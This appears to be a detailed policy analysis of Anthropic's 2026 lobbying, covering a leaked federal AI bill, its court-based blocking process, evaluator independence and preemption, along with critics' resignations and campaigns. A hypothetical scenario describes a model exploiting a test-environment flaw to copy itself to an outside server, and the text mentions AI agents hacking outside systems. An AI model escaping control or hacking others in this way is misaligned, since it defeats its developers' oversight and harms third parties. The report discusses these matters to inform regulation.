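In 2026 Anthropic moved towards supporting stricter rules and openly disagreed with OpenAI about Massachusetts and the liability shield. This does not fit Samin's 2025 argument that whenever Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, they ended up closer to OpenAI. Some safety groups were happy to work alongside Anthropic in the states, but many safety advocates criticised the company when its draft bill leaked in October.

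Amodei explains the change by saying that Anthropic had always pressed for what was politically possible. In the June essay he wrote that earlier measures such as transparency laws were not enough, but "have felt like all that was possible". He repeated the point in December, describing the company's approach as pragmatic and aimed at the strictest rules that could work in the political conditions of the time, according to 凤凰网. The history of state bills gives him some support, since CSIS found in its comparison that the strictest proposals failed while more moderate ones became law.

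But Amodei gives a different explanation in the same essay, writing that transparency was "the right approach at that time" because the risks were still unclear. The two explanations are compatible, but only the first implies that Anthropic wanted stronger laws than it could get. If transparency was the right approach, Anthropic was getting roughly what it wanted.

The essay also gives Anthropic too much credit for New York's RAISE Act. Amodei listed it among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass, but Jack Clark had criticised the stronger version, and Anthropic praised the law only after the governor had signed a weaker one. What frontier developers tell governors partly determines which laws are politically possible, and in this case Anthropic did not help to make a stronger law possible.

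A less flattering explanation, which fits the timing, is that Anthropic asked for stricter rules once they were likely anyway. By the time Anthropic published the framework, Illinois legislators had approved audits, and Obernolte and Trahan had proposed licensed evaluators. The White House had ordered a voluntary programme for testing models before release, and senior officials had talked about compulsory licensing. Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February, so it knew about the danger well before the public did, yet it did not publish its proposal for binding rules until June. Presumably some of that delay was spent writing a detailed proposal.

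This explanation fits Massachusetts poorly, since strict rules were far from certain there and OpenAI opposed them. It also presents the change in political mood as external to Anthropic, although the company's own model did much to cause it. The framework also appeared at roughly the time when, as Anthropic had told Governor Newsom in 2024, stricter rules might start to make sense.

The simplest reading is that Anthropic really did change its mind about what the law should require, at a time when doing so had also become much easier. Its support in Illinois doesn't show whether it acted from conviction or convenience, because nearly everyone who mattered there was in favour. Massachusetts is a better test. Anthropic has until January 5 to persuade the House negotiators to keep the evaluations, and how hard it tries will be better evidence than its endorsement on X, which took little effort.

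## October 2026: Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Three people who knew about the effort spoke to its reporters anonymously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Many people in the AI safety community disagreed, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Four days after the leak, Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) described the company as on the defensive.

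Critics had spent two years passing on rumours about Anthropic's private lobbying. The leaked draft let them compare what the company had asked for with what it was saying in public.

The draft also mattered because Congress had not settled on a bill, and a senator who preferred a lighter law could have pointed out that even Anthropic was content with one. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July, was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than that bill would give it.

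### How the draft would work

Much of the draft resembled existing state laws. Frontier developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. The argument was mostly about how the government could stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim describe the main steps:

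1. An independent evaluator registers with Commerce and periodically checks a developer and its frontier models. The developer can pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it must petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has written.
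4. The judge decides whether the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge must also consider the harm that an order "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public".

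A court order could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but no federal "department, agency, or officer" could do so.

The threshold in step 4 got most of the headlines, but it is not unusual. The FRONTIER Act has the same figures, and Politico noted that the wording mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53. SB 53 uses the threshold to define the dangers that a developer has to plan for, which leaves out very little, since a plan to prevent a billion-dollar cyberattack will also help to prevent a smaller one. In Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, the threshold also limits when the government can stop a model, so officials could not use the new power against a model that was about to help somebody kill 40 people.

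TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny quotes, called the dangers in the draft "a little bit far afield" from recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems. That is unfair, because the draft lists both cyberattacks and escapes. But those incidents would be hard to act on, because none that companies have reported appears to have caused $1 billion of damage. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the next one might.

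The spokesperson's claim that the bill represents Anthropic's framework is only partly right. In June, Anthropic suggested that an agency could act once a developer or its evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The draft would make it harder to stop a model in two ways. Commerce would have to prove the danger again to a judge, who would not have to defer to the evaluator's finding, and the danger would have to be imminent.

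### An escaped model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer is testing a model it plans to release in three weeks. The model finds a flaw in its test environment, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for nine hours before engineers notice and delete the copy. Nobody is hurt. The developer fixes the flaw and keeps its release date. The developer's evaluator, halfway through an assessment, thinks the model would probably escape again, and that a copy left running longer could do billions of dollars of damage through cyberattacks.

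Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would presumably have to report the escape to Commerce as a critical safety incident. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If the assessment took another month, the model could be on sale before the 72 hours began. A conscientious evaluator would tell Commerce sooner, but the draft would not require it to.

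Commerce would then have to go to court. It could easily show that the danger came from a listed cause, since the model had already escaped once. Showing that the danger was imminent would be harder, because the escaped copy was gone and the developer said it had fixed the flaw. The evaluator knows the model better than anyone else outside the company, but the judge would owe the evaluator's opinion no special weight. The judge might rule within days, but the developer could release the model until then.

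Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have 72 hours from when it decided the risk was imminent, even if it hadn't finished its assessment. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model on a preliminary finding, and could do so before giving notice if the danger left no time for it. The suspension would last up to 45 days, during which the Secretary would have to make a full written finding or lift the suspension. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court.

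The developer would also have to report the escape itself, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill's exception for tests covers only deception that the test was designed to provoke. Engineers who asked the model to try to trick them would not have to report every success, but the developer would still have to report it if the model actually reached an outside server.

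**Under existing state law**, California might never learn of the escape. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped through an existing security gap without deceiving its developer might not qualify. California could fine the developer if it had broken its own published safety framework, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois give no official the power to block a release.

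| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Existing state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Commerce Secretary | Nobody |
| When the evaluator must warn officials | 72 hours after completing its assessment | 72 hours after deciding the risk is imminent | No such duty |
| What happens while the two sides argue | The developer can release the model | The model can stay off for up to 45 days | The developer can release the model |

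Anthropic's draft would create a power that no state AI law contains. But the power would be slow to use, which is a serious flaw because it is meant for emergencies. A rule that protects a developer from a mistaken order does little harm if the danger is a year away, but may delay the order until it is too late if the danger is a week away.

### Evaluators chosen and paid by developers

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced, objected that the draft included no standards or licences for evaluators and let them certify themselves. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

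The draft's main protection is a rule that payment cannot depend on the results. The rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year. Suppose an evaluator charges a flat $5 million. It gets that fee whether it approves a dangerous model or reports the danger to Commerce, but it probably keeps the client if it approves the model, and may lose that client and any others that want to avoid such reports if it doesn't. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and an agency that was too strict could lose the next deal to a rival.

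Anthropic had suggested remedies in its June framework, such as having the government assign evaluators at random. But Mowshowitz says the draft lets the lab pick its evaluator, so it is fair to ask why Anthropic left out its own remedies.

The FRONTIER Act solves only part of the problem. Its licensed evaluators must show they are independent of the industry, but only the very largest developers have to hire one. For the yearly compliance audit, a developer can hire and pay an ordinary auditor, as long as the auditor is competent and neither has a financial interest in the other. Bullock had made much the same complaint about the Illinois audits, which Anthropic and most safety groups supported. His objection is good, but it applies to most audit rules legislators have proposed so far. It is more serious for Anthropic's draft because the draft would also stop states from setting stricter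 rules for evaluators.

### What the judge would weigh

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". One of his objections was that it directs the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm to the public from failing to block it.

The best reply is that the judge would already have considered the danger, because nobody could block a model without first showing an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. But this makes the instruction stranger, because it is not obvious why the developer's losses should matter much once a court has found that a model may be about to kill more than 50 people.

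Suppose the model in the earlier example would bring in $50 million a day, so that a 45-day suspension would cost the developer $2.25 billion. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in that time, an expected loss of $10 billion. A judge who compared the two figures would block the model. But the developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had told the judge to weigh the developer's loss and had not mentioned the expected loss from a disaster. Judges often assume that Congress had a reason for leaving something off a list.

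Federal judges normally weigh the harm to both sides and the public interest before issuing this kind of order. If the draft had contained no instruction, a judge would probably have done the same here. Calvin's objection is therefore right, and Anthropic could meet it by adding a clause about the harm of leaving the model alone. But that would not make the process faster, and speed matters more.

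### What states and federal agencies could no longer do

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This would include the main parts of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and the evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. The draft would not override laws on child safety and civil rights. Hashim writes that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

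Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. He is right, though the existing power to get one is weak. No state AI law provides for such an order, so a state attorney general would have to rely on an older, more general law such as public nuisance, which lets courts stop activities that endanger the public. A judge might well refuse to apply it to a model that had not yet hurt anyone, but under the draft the attorney general could not seek the order at all.

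The larger loss would be laws that states have not passed yet. A future governor of New York, for example, might want to restore the ban on dangerous releases that Governor Hochul removed from the RAISE Act, especially after a year in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Hashim and Calvin read the draft as barring New York from doing so.

The draft would also give the federal government little room to adapt. According to Hashim, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing institute, said that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year.

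This is the hardest objection for Anthropic to answer, because the company has made the same point itself. In 2024 it warned California against locking the industry into poor practices, and in 2025 it wanted regulators to be able to update SB 53's rules. A year later it gave Congress a draft under which only Congress could update the rules. Hashim points out that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself by 2027. Congress had been trying and failing to settle the dispute over state AI laws since 2025, so it seems poorly suited to be the only body that can update the rules as AI changes.

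There is a case for fixed rules, because an agency that can tighten its standards can also loosen them or use them against a company that has annoyed the president. Anthropic had good reason to worry about that in 2026. But a bill could guard against political abuse by requiring public consultation, court review or a supermajority vote of an independent board before a standard changes. A complete ban on standards also shields developers from regulators who would set good ones.

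### What the draft did better than the FRONTIER Act

Some of the draft's fiercest critics admitted that it had good parts. Hashim thought it handled developers' security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. Calvin also said it had good provisions. Mowshowitz called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

The part on automated research fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, serious crimes by AI systems acting alone, and escapes. The definition does not mention AI systems that speed up the development of more dangerous AI, which Anthropic had listed as one of four dangers in its framework. A developer could therefore comply with the Act while handing most of its research to AI agents and saying little about whether that was safe.

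But Politico's list of the grounds on which a judge could block a model does not include automated research. The draft might require a developer to manage this risk, yet Commerce could not ask a court to stop a model because of it until it threatened to lead to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. Similarly, good security rules help a careful developer and give outsiders something to check, but the draft would leave the government with few options if a developer followed them badly.

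A bill that combined these parts with the FRONTIER Act's licensing and emergency powers would have been better than either one. Anthropic could have asked for such a bill by circulating amendments to the FRONTIER Act instead of a rival draft.

### Anthony Cimino's defence

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on X over the weekend after the leak. He identified four main criticisms, about preemption, model blocking, risk thresholds and updates to the rules. Mowshowitz replied with a long post, claiming in its title that Anthropic did not understand what was wrong.

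On preemption, Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had said Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". He said the draft preserved state liability law, let states protect whistleblowers and favoured the states in doubtful cases. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law unless it limited regulation somehow. He conceded that the wording was "not precise enough", and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz thought this was better than standing by the text, but still unacceptable, because the federal standard in the draft was not very strong.

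Cimino's account of the history is also doubtful. In 2025 Amodei was willing to let a transparency standard alone override state laws, and Anthropic's terms for preemption became strict only in 2026.

Cimino compared the draft with two areas where federal law already overrides state law, nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both areas, the states gave way to a powerful federal regulator, which is the bargain that Anthropic's critics wanted. Nobody can run a commercial nuclear reactor without a federal licence, and new high-risk medical devices generally need federal approval before anyone can sell them. But under the draft, Commerce could not require permission for anything and would have to go to court to stop a model that it thought was about to cause a catastrophe.

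Cimino's case for involving a judge was stronger. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but said stopping a model was a substantial power that somebody could abuse. Anthropic had in mind the June export controls, which the Trump administration imposed after what Politico called a whirlwind series of phone calls.

Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the government could already shut down a model and argue about it later, as it had in June, but only in a chaotic way that damaged America's relations with its allies. He wanted a formal process in which the government could act first and the developer could quickly challenge it in court. He also disliked the comparison with workplaces, because a workplace accident is limited in size, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible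 to undo. Even workplace law is faster than Cimino's description suggests, since it lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

Congress could protect developers without much difficulty, and without leaving a dangerous model running, by letting Commerce suspend a model for two weeks on its own authority and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. A vindictive official could then cost a company two weeks of sales. The company could survive that loss, whereas a model that can build biological weapons could do much more damage in the same period.

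Two of Cimino's statements also appear to conflict with the draft. He said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", but the draft requires Commerce to prove its case separately and requires the judge not to defer to the evaluator. He also said the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, while Politico reported that it explicitly barred every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. Those two accounts could both be true if the ban covers only orders based on catastrophic risk. But then the administration could still do to Anthropic what it did in June, and the draft would protect the company much less than critics assumed.

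Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold figures from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz accepted that they had always been a compromise between people who feared disasters and an industry that feared overregulation. He thought the balance had changed now that there had been real incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both were right, and since the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, its supporters have as much reason as Anthropic to reconsider them.

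Mowshowitz's broader complaint was that Cimino treated the draft as a good proposal with some imprecise wording. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government could not enforce rules against everybody. The text partly supports him, because nearly all its omissions favour the developer. It would be odd for imprecise drafting to produce a slow blocking power, unlicensed evaluators, a one-sided instruction to judges and a ban on later standards without one comparable mistake in the other direction. The simplest explanation is that whoever wrote the draft was thinking mainly about how the government might mistreat a company like Anthropic. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic was founded to deal with a different danger.

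### Whether the draft contradicted Anthropic's public position

Before the leak, the charge that Anthropic said one thing in public and another in private rested mostly on anonymous accounts. The draft is much better evidence, but it only partly proves the charge.

Anthropic had openly supported letting a strong federal law preempt state laws. Its head of state policy had also told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger safety laws and raise the standard nationwide. These positions are compatible if state laws are meant to fill the gap until Congress passes a better one.

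The public did not know how little Anthropic would accept in return. Its stated condition was a federal law that matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The draft did not meet that condition, because it weakened the role of evaluators and made the blocking power depend on an imminent danger. Mowshowitz says the company was still circulating it in September. In the same few months that it publicly backed compulsory evaluations in Massachusetts, Anthropic privately offered Congress a bill that would have overridden them and required no licence for evaluators.

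Anthropic could defend the draft as a starting point for discussion, as Cimino more or less did. But companies usually begin a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get, so if this was Anthropic's opening offer, the final law would probably have been weaker still. If the draft was closer to what the company wanted, Anthropic's public framework was misleading. The kindest explanation is that its policy staff tried to write a bill that a divided Congress might pass and gave away too much. That would be bad judgement rather than dishonesty, though it would have had the same effect on the law.

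### Nathan Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin was not satisfied with Cimino's answer, so he published a list of nine things Anthropic had done in the past year and asked, in effect, what kind of company it was. Amodei replied at length. He said he was a fan of Calvin's investigative work, and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism "basically every day". The table combines Calvin's list with Mowshowitz's summary of the reply.

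| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business that began before his call to pace the frontier |
| 2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Same |
| 4. It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Same |
| 5. The new RSP drops promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk | The company needs the flexibility |
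| 6. It wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models used internally | Same |
| 7. It told Congress that Claude's hacking of outsiders was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then walked this back | Could have been handled better |
| 8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House agreement on AI | Same |
| 9. It shared the draft bill with Congress | Same |

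Amodei took responsibility for the last three, but did not think they reflected badly on the company overall, since a company that never makes a mistake is probably being too cautious. He also argued that many of the items followed from Anthropic's strategy of racing to the top.

He then gave his own list of things that had cost Anthropic money and improved safety. It included:

- helping to pass SB 53 and other state laws;
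- very strict filters against biological misuse;
- delaying the release of its Mythos models;
- his essay calling for binding regulation;
- a clash with the US Department of War;
- support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies;
- long public reports on the risks of its models;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list.

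Mowshowitz agreed that these measures had been expensive and did not think any of them was a cynical scheme. But he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, some of which the public might not know about.

Some of Amodei's list is impressive. Strict biological filters annoy paying customers, and the company said it had blocked what might have been real attempts to make weapons. His description of SB 53 as politically perilous is also fair, since the White House's AI adviser attacked Anthropic the month after it endorsed the bill. But he said that AI regulation was "very unpopular" at the time. It was unpopular with the administration and much of the industry, but a poll the year before had found clear support among California voters for the much stricter SB 1047.

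Comparing the two lists is a problem because a good deed on one does not cancel a bad one on the other. Strict filters on Claude do nothing about a badly written federal law, which would apply to every developer. A measure can also be a heavy burden on Anthropic and do little for safety, or be a light burden and do a lot. Anthropic could have left the one-sided instruction out of the draft without sacrificing anything.

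Amodei's answer to the first four items, that they are ordinary business, also does not help much, because Calvin was asking whether Anthropic was behaving like an ordinary AI company. The better defence is the race to the top. On that theory, Anthropic needs the chips and the $500 billion of computing power to have influence over rivals and lawmakers. But this makes the ninth item much more important than the others. Anthropic's influence got it a hearing with the congressional offices working on AI safety, and it used that hearing to offer them a bill that was weaker in important ways than the one already before the House. If Anthropic does that regularly, its influence no longer justifies the first four items.

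The items about the Responsible Scaling Policy are also relevant to the bill. Anthropic's old promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough was voluntary, and its critics had always warned that a company could drop such promises when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's argument for flexibility is reasonable if its rivals would carry on without it. But a company that no longer trusts itself to stop alone has more reason to want a government that can stop every company, and the draft would have made that difficult.

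The compliance framework shows what can go wrong with a transparency rule. In 2025, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it already did under its RSP and would hold all covered models "to this standard". By writing a separate and weaker framework for the state to enforce, Anthropic could keep its more demanding commitments in a voluntary document and reduce its legal risk. Any company with competent lawyers would consider doing this, which may be why Amodei did not regard it as a mistake. But the weaker framework is also the best argument for letting an agency set minimum standards, because if even Anthropic promises less when its promises are enforceable, less careful competitors will presumably promise even less.

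Amodei's admission about the draft leaves open the main question of whether Anthropic had asked for the wrong things, or had only circulated the bill too early or worded it carelessly. Cimino had admitted to some careless wording. Calvin and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had asked for the wrong things. Amodei did not say in October whether he agreed with them, and he later said he had not read the draft.

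## September to November 2026: resignations and public campaigns against the company

The argument over Anthropic's leaked draft was about what the company should ask Congress for. By then, other critics, several of whom had worked at Anthropic, had begun to ask whether people who worry about AI should support the company at all. They doubted that any influence over the law could make up for adding another strong competitor to the AI race, whereas most earlier critics of Anthropic's lobbying had accused it of misusing that influence.

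### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his long social media post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. By his account, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

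*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that followed the post and grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

In November Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. None of the bills Anthropic had lobbied on goes nearly that far.

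Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, and Coxon's post prompted him to explain why. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was joining the independent evaluator METR. He thought the public should demand four things:

- more disclosure of how fast AI capabilities are improving and how close companies are to recursive self-improvement;
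- stricter reporting of safety incidents and near-misses;
- safety frameworks that meet minimum standards;
- independent assessments of whether companies meet those standards.

Existing state laws cover these only partly. Anthropic had opposed state standards for safety plans in 2024, and its leaked draft would have stopped federal officials from setting standards for evaluators. Benton was therefore asking for something the company had resisted, but he wrote that the problem was "not about one particular company". He also wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's at Hugging Face partly through luck.

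He also thought holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He was optimistic about the technical side but said political will was missing. He also said companies that agreed to hold back together would risk breaking antitrust law. He doubted that political will would appear while a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. His plan was to make the companies' work visible first, a much more modest demand than a ban and one legislators had already started to act on.

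### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two senior researchers at Anthropic backed much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

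Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger is sincere and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before there was money in them. Otherwise it would be easy to dismiss the warning as marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

Neither man was agreeing that safety-minded people should leave, but the point they confirmed matters for the law. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a transparency rule can at most make a company disclose that it has no adequate plan, and somebody would still need the power to stop the company from going ahead.

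Many other employees had already asked governments for help. In July, 1,134 people at companies building frontier models, including Amodei, signed an open letter described in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan puts the eventual total at more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Fortune (2026), which found the wording careful and slightly vague. Because they asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so, a chief executive could sign without changing anything at his company.

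Anthropic's official response to Coxon was more guarded than its researchers' responses. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out when to slow down. The policy was an awkward example because in February the company had removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

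Amodei did no better when Anderson Cooper questioned him on television. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, recounts that Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, insisting that Coxon had not been mainly concerned about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, and his post supports him, since it criticised both of his employers.

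### Yoshua Bengio's argument for leaving

Bengio is one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. On October 8 he addressed an open letter to researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*, published by Transformer, argued roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are building systems that they do not know how to control, and no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.
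2. No company and no country is prepared to build such systems safely, so it does not help for the "right" one to get there first.
3. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model out.
4. Governments are not on track to regulate the companies in time, even though the companies ask for it.
5. Organisations outside the race can build safer AI if they have enough time and people.

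He concluded that people who truly prioritise safety should leave the frontier companies. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and admitted that they had access to far more information and resources than the public.

Staff had given their main reasons for staying before Bengio wrote. Hubinger and Marks accepted most of what he says about control. But people who agree that the danger is unacceptable still have to ask whether leaving would reduce it. Benton described former colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon told Time that many had settled into "almost resignation" and were just trying to do their own work safely.

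Bengio's claim that nobody is prepared is not a full answer to them, because Anthropic's theory requires only that it be safer than its rivals. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a rival built it first, and a 10% chance if Anthropic did. Neither figure is acceptable, but someone who helped Anthropic win would have halved the risk. If Anthropic's presence makes everybody rush, however, and the two figures rise to 40% and 25%, then even if Anthropic wins, the risk is higher than the 20% the world would have faced without it. Nobody knows the real figures, so careful people can disagree about whether to work there.

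His point about safety work is also incomplete. Such work can make a model less dangerous without slowing anything down, and some of it is possible only inside a company. Carlsmith (2025), for example, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. An outsider could only criticise that character. Bengio's argument is more convincing when applied to people who make models more capable, because their work adds to the race more directly. Mikhail Samin had made the same distinction in 2025.

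Bengio's claim that good laws will arrive too late most weakens Anthropic's case for itself. The company says that one benefit of being at the frontier is its influence over the law. If good laws will come too late, that influence is worth much less, however well Anthropic uses it. Bengio gave little evidence for his pessimism, and in 2026 Illinois had a law requiring audits and the FRONTIER Act was before the House. But the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and staff at the AI companies expect dangerous systems within a few years.

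Bengio is recruiting as well as warning. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says that it and others like it lack "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Recruiting gives him an interest in the conclusion, but his financial stake is hardly comparable to that of the people he is writing to. The larger uncertainty is whether LawZero can finish in time and whether the companies would use what it builds.

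One resignation also does little to slow a company with more than 5,000 employees, since it can hire a replacement. If most of a safety team left at once, the company would find it much harder to replace them or reassure its customers. But it might then do less safety work, which is what the people who stay fear.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It said that Anthropic was racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite the company's own warnings that people might lose control of such AI or that a few might use it to gain too much power. It accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement concluded that Anthropic "is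 not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its attempt to amass power. The organisers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were racing too, but said that only Anthropic presented itself as an AI safety company.

The site launched with about 90 names, including Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig, and a former prime minister of Nepal. Soares, Samin, Max Tegmark and Holly Elmore signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

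*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) says that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, organised the campaign. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also says that CAIS led it, and reports more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. But CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), announced that CAIS had "joined a rare coalition". That wording seems to understate CAIS's role, which matters more because the campaign was about misleading branding.

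The phrase "self-serving regulation" in the Statement's charge about lobbying can be read in two opposite ways. In its announcement, CAIS accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which most critics in the AI safety community had been complaining about since 2024. But the phrase can also mean strict rules that burden smaller competitors, which White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting. People who thought SB 1047 was too weak could therefore sign alongside people who thought it should never have existed. This ambiguity helped bring them together, but it makes the Statement nearly useless to a legislator deciding how to vote.

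The record supports the CAIS version in some cases. Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047's penalties, and its leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. But the company also backed the strictest state bill of 2026, in Massachusetts, and opposed a liability shield that would have protected Anthropic itself. The word "quietly" is also doubtful, at least for the RSP's biggest change, because Anthropic published the new policy and outsiders analysed it.

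According to Constantin, CAIS said that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. But Nolan found that the company's prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The listing still raised more than $81 billion, the most in history.

Later that month, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to Nolan's question about the company's direction by saying that it had tried to show that an AI developer could be careful and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The reply did not address the lobbying or the weaker RSP.

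The names on the site at launch did not include Bengio, Coxon, Benton, Nathan Calvin or Zvi Mowshowitz. They may not have been asked, so their absence does not show that they disagreed with it. Mowshowitz had explained in October why he found the company hard to judge as a whole. He appreciated that it sometimes took bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but found other decisions deeply disappointing.

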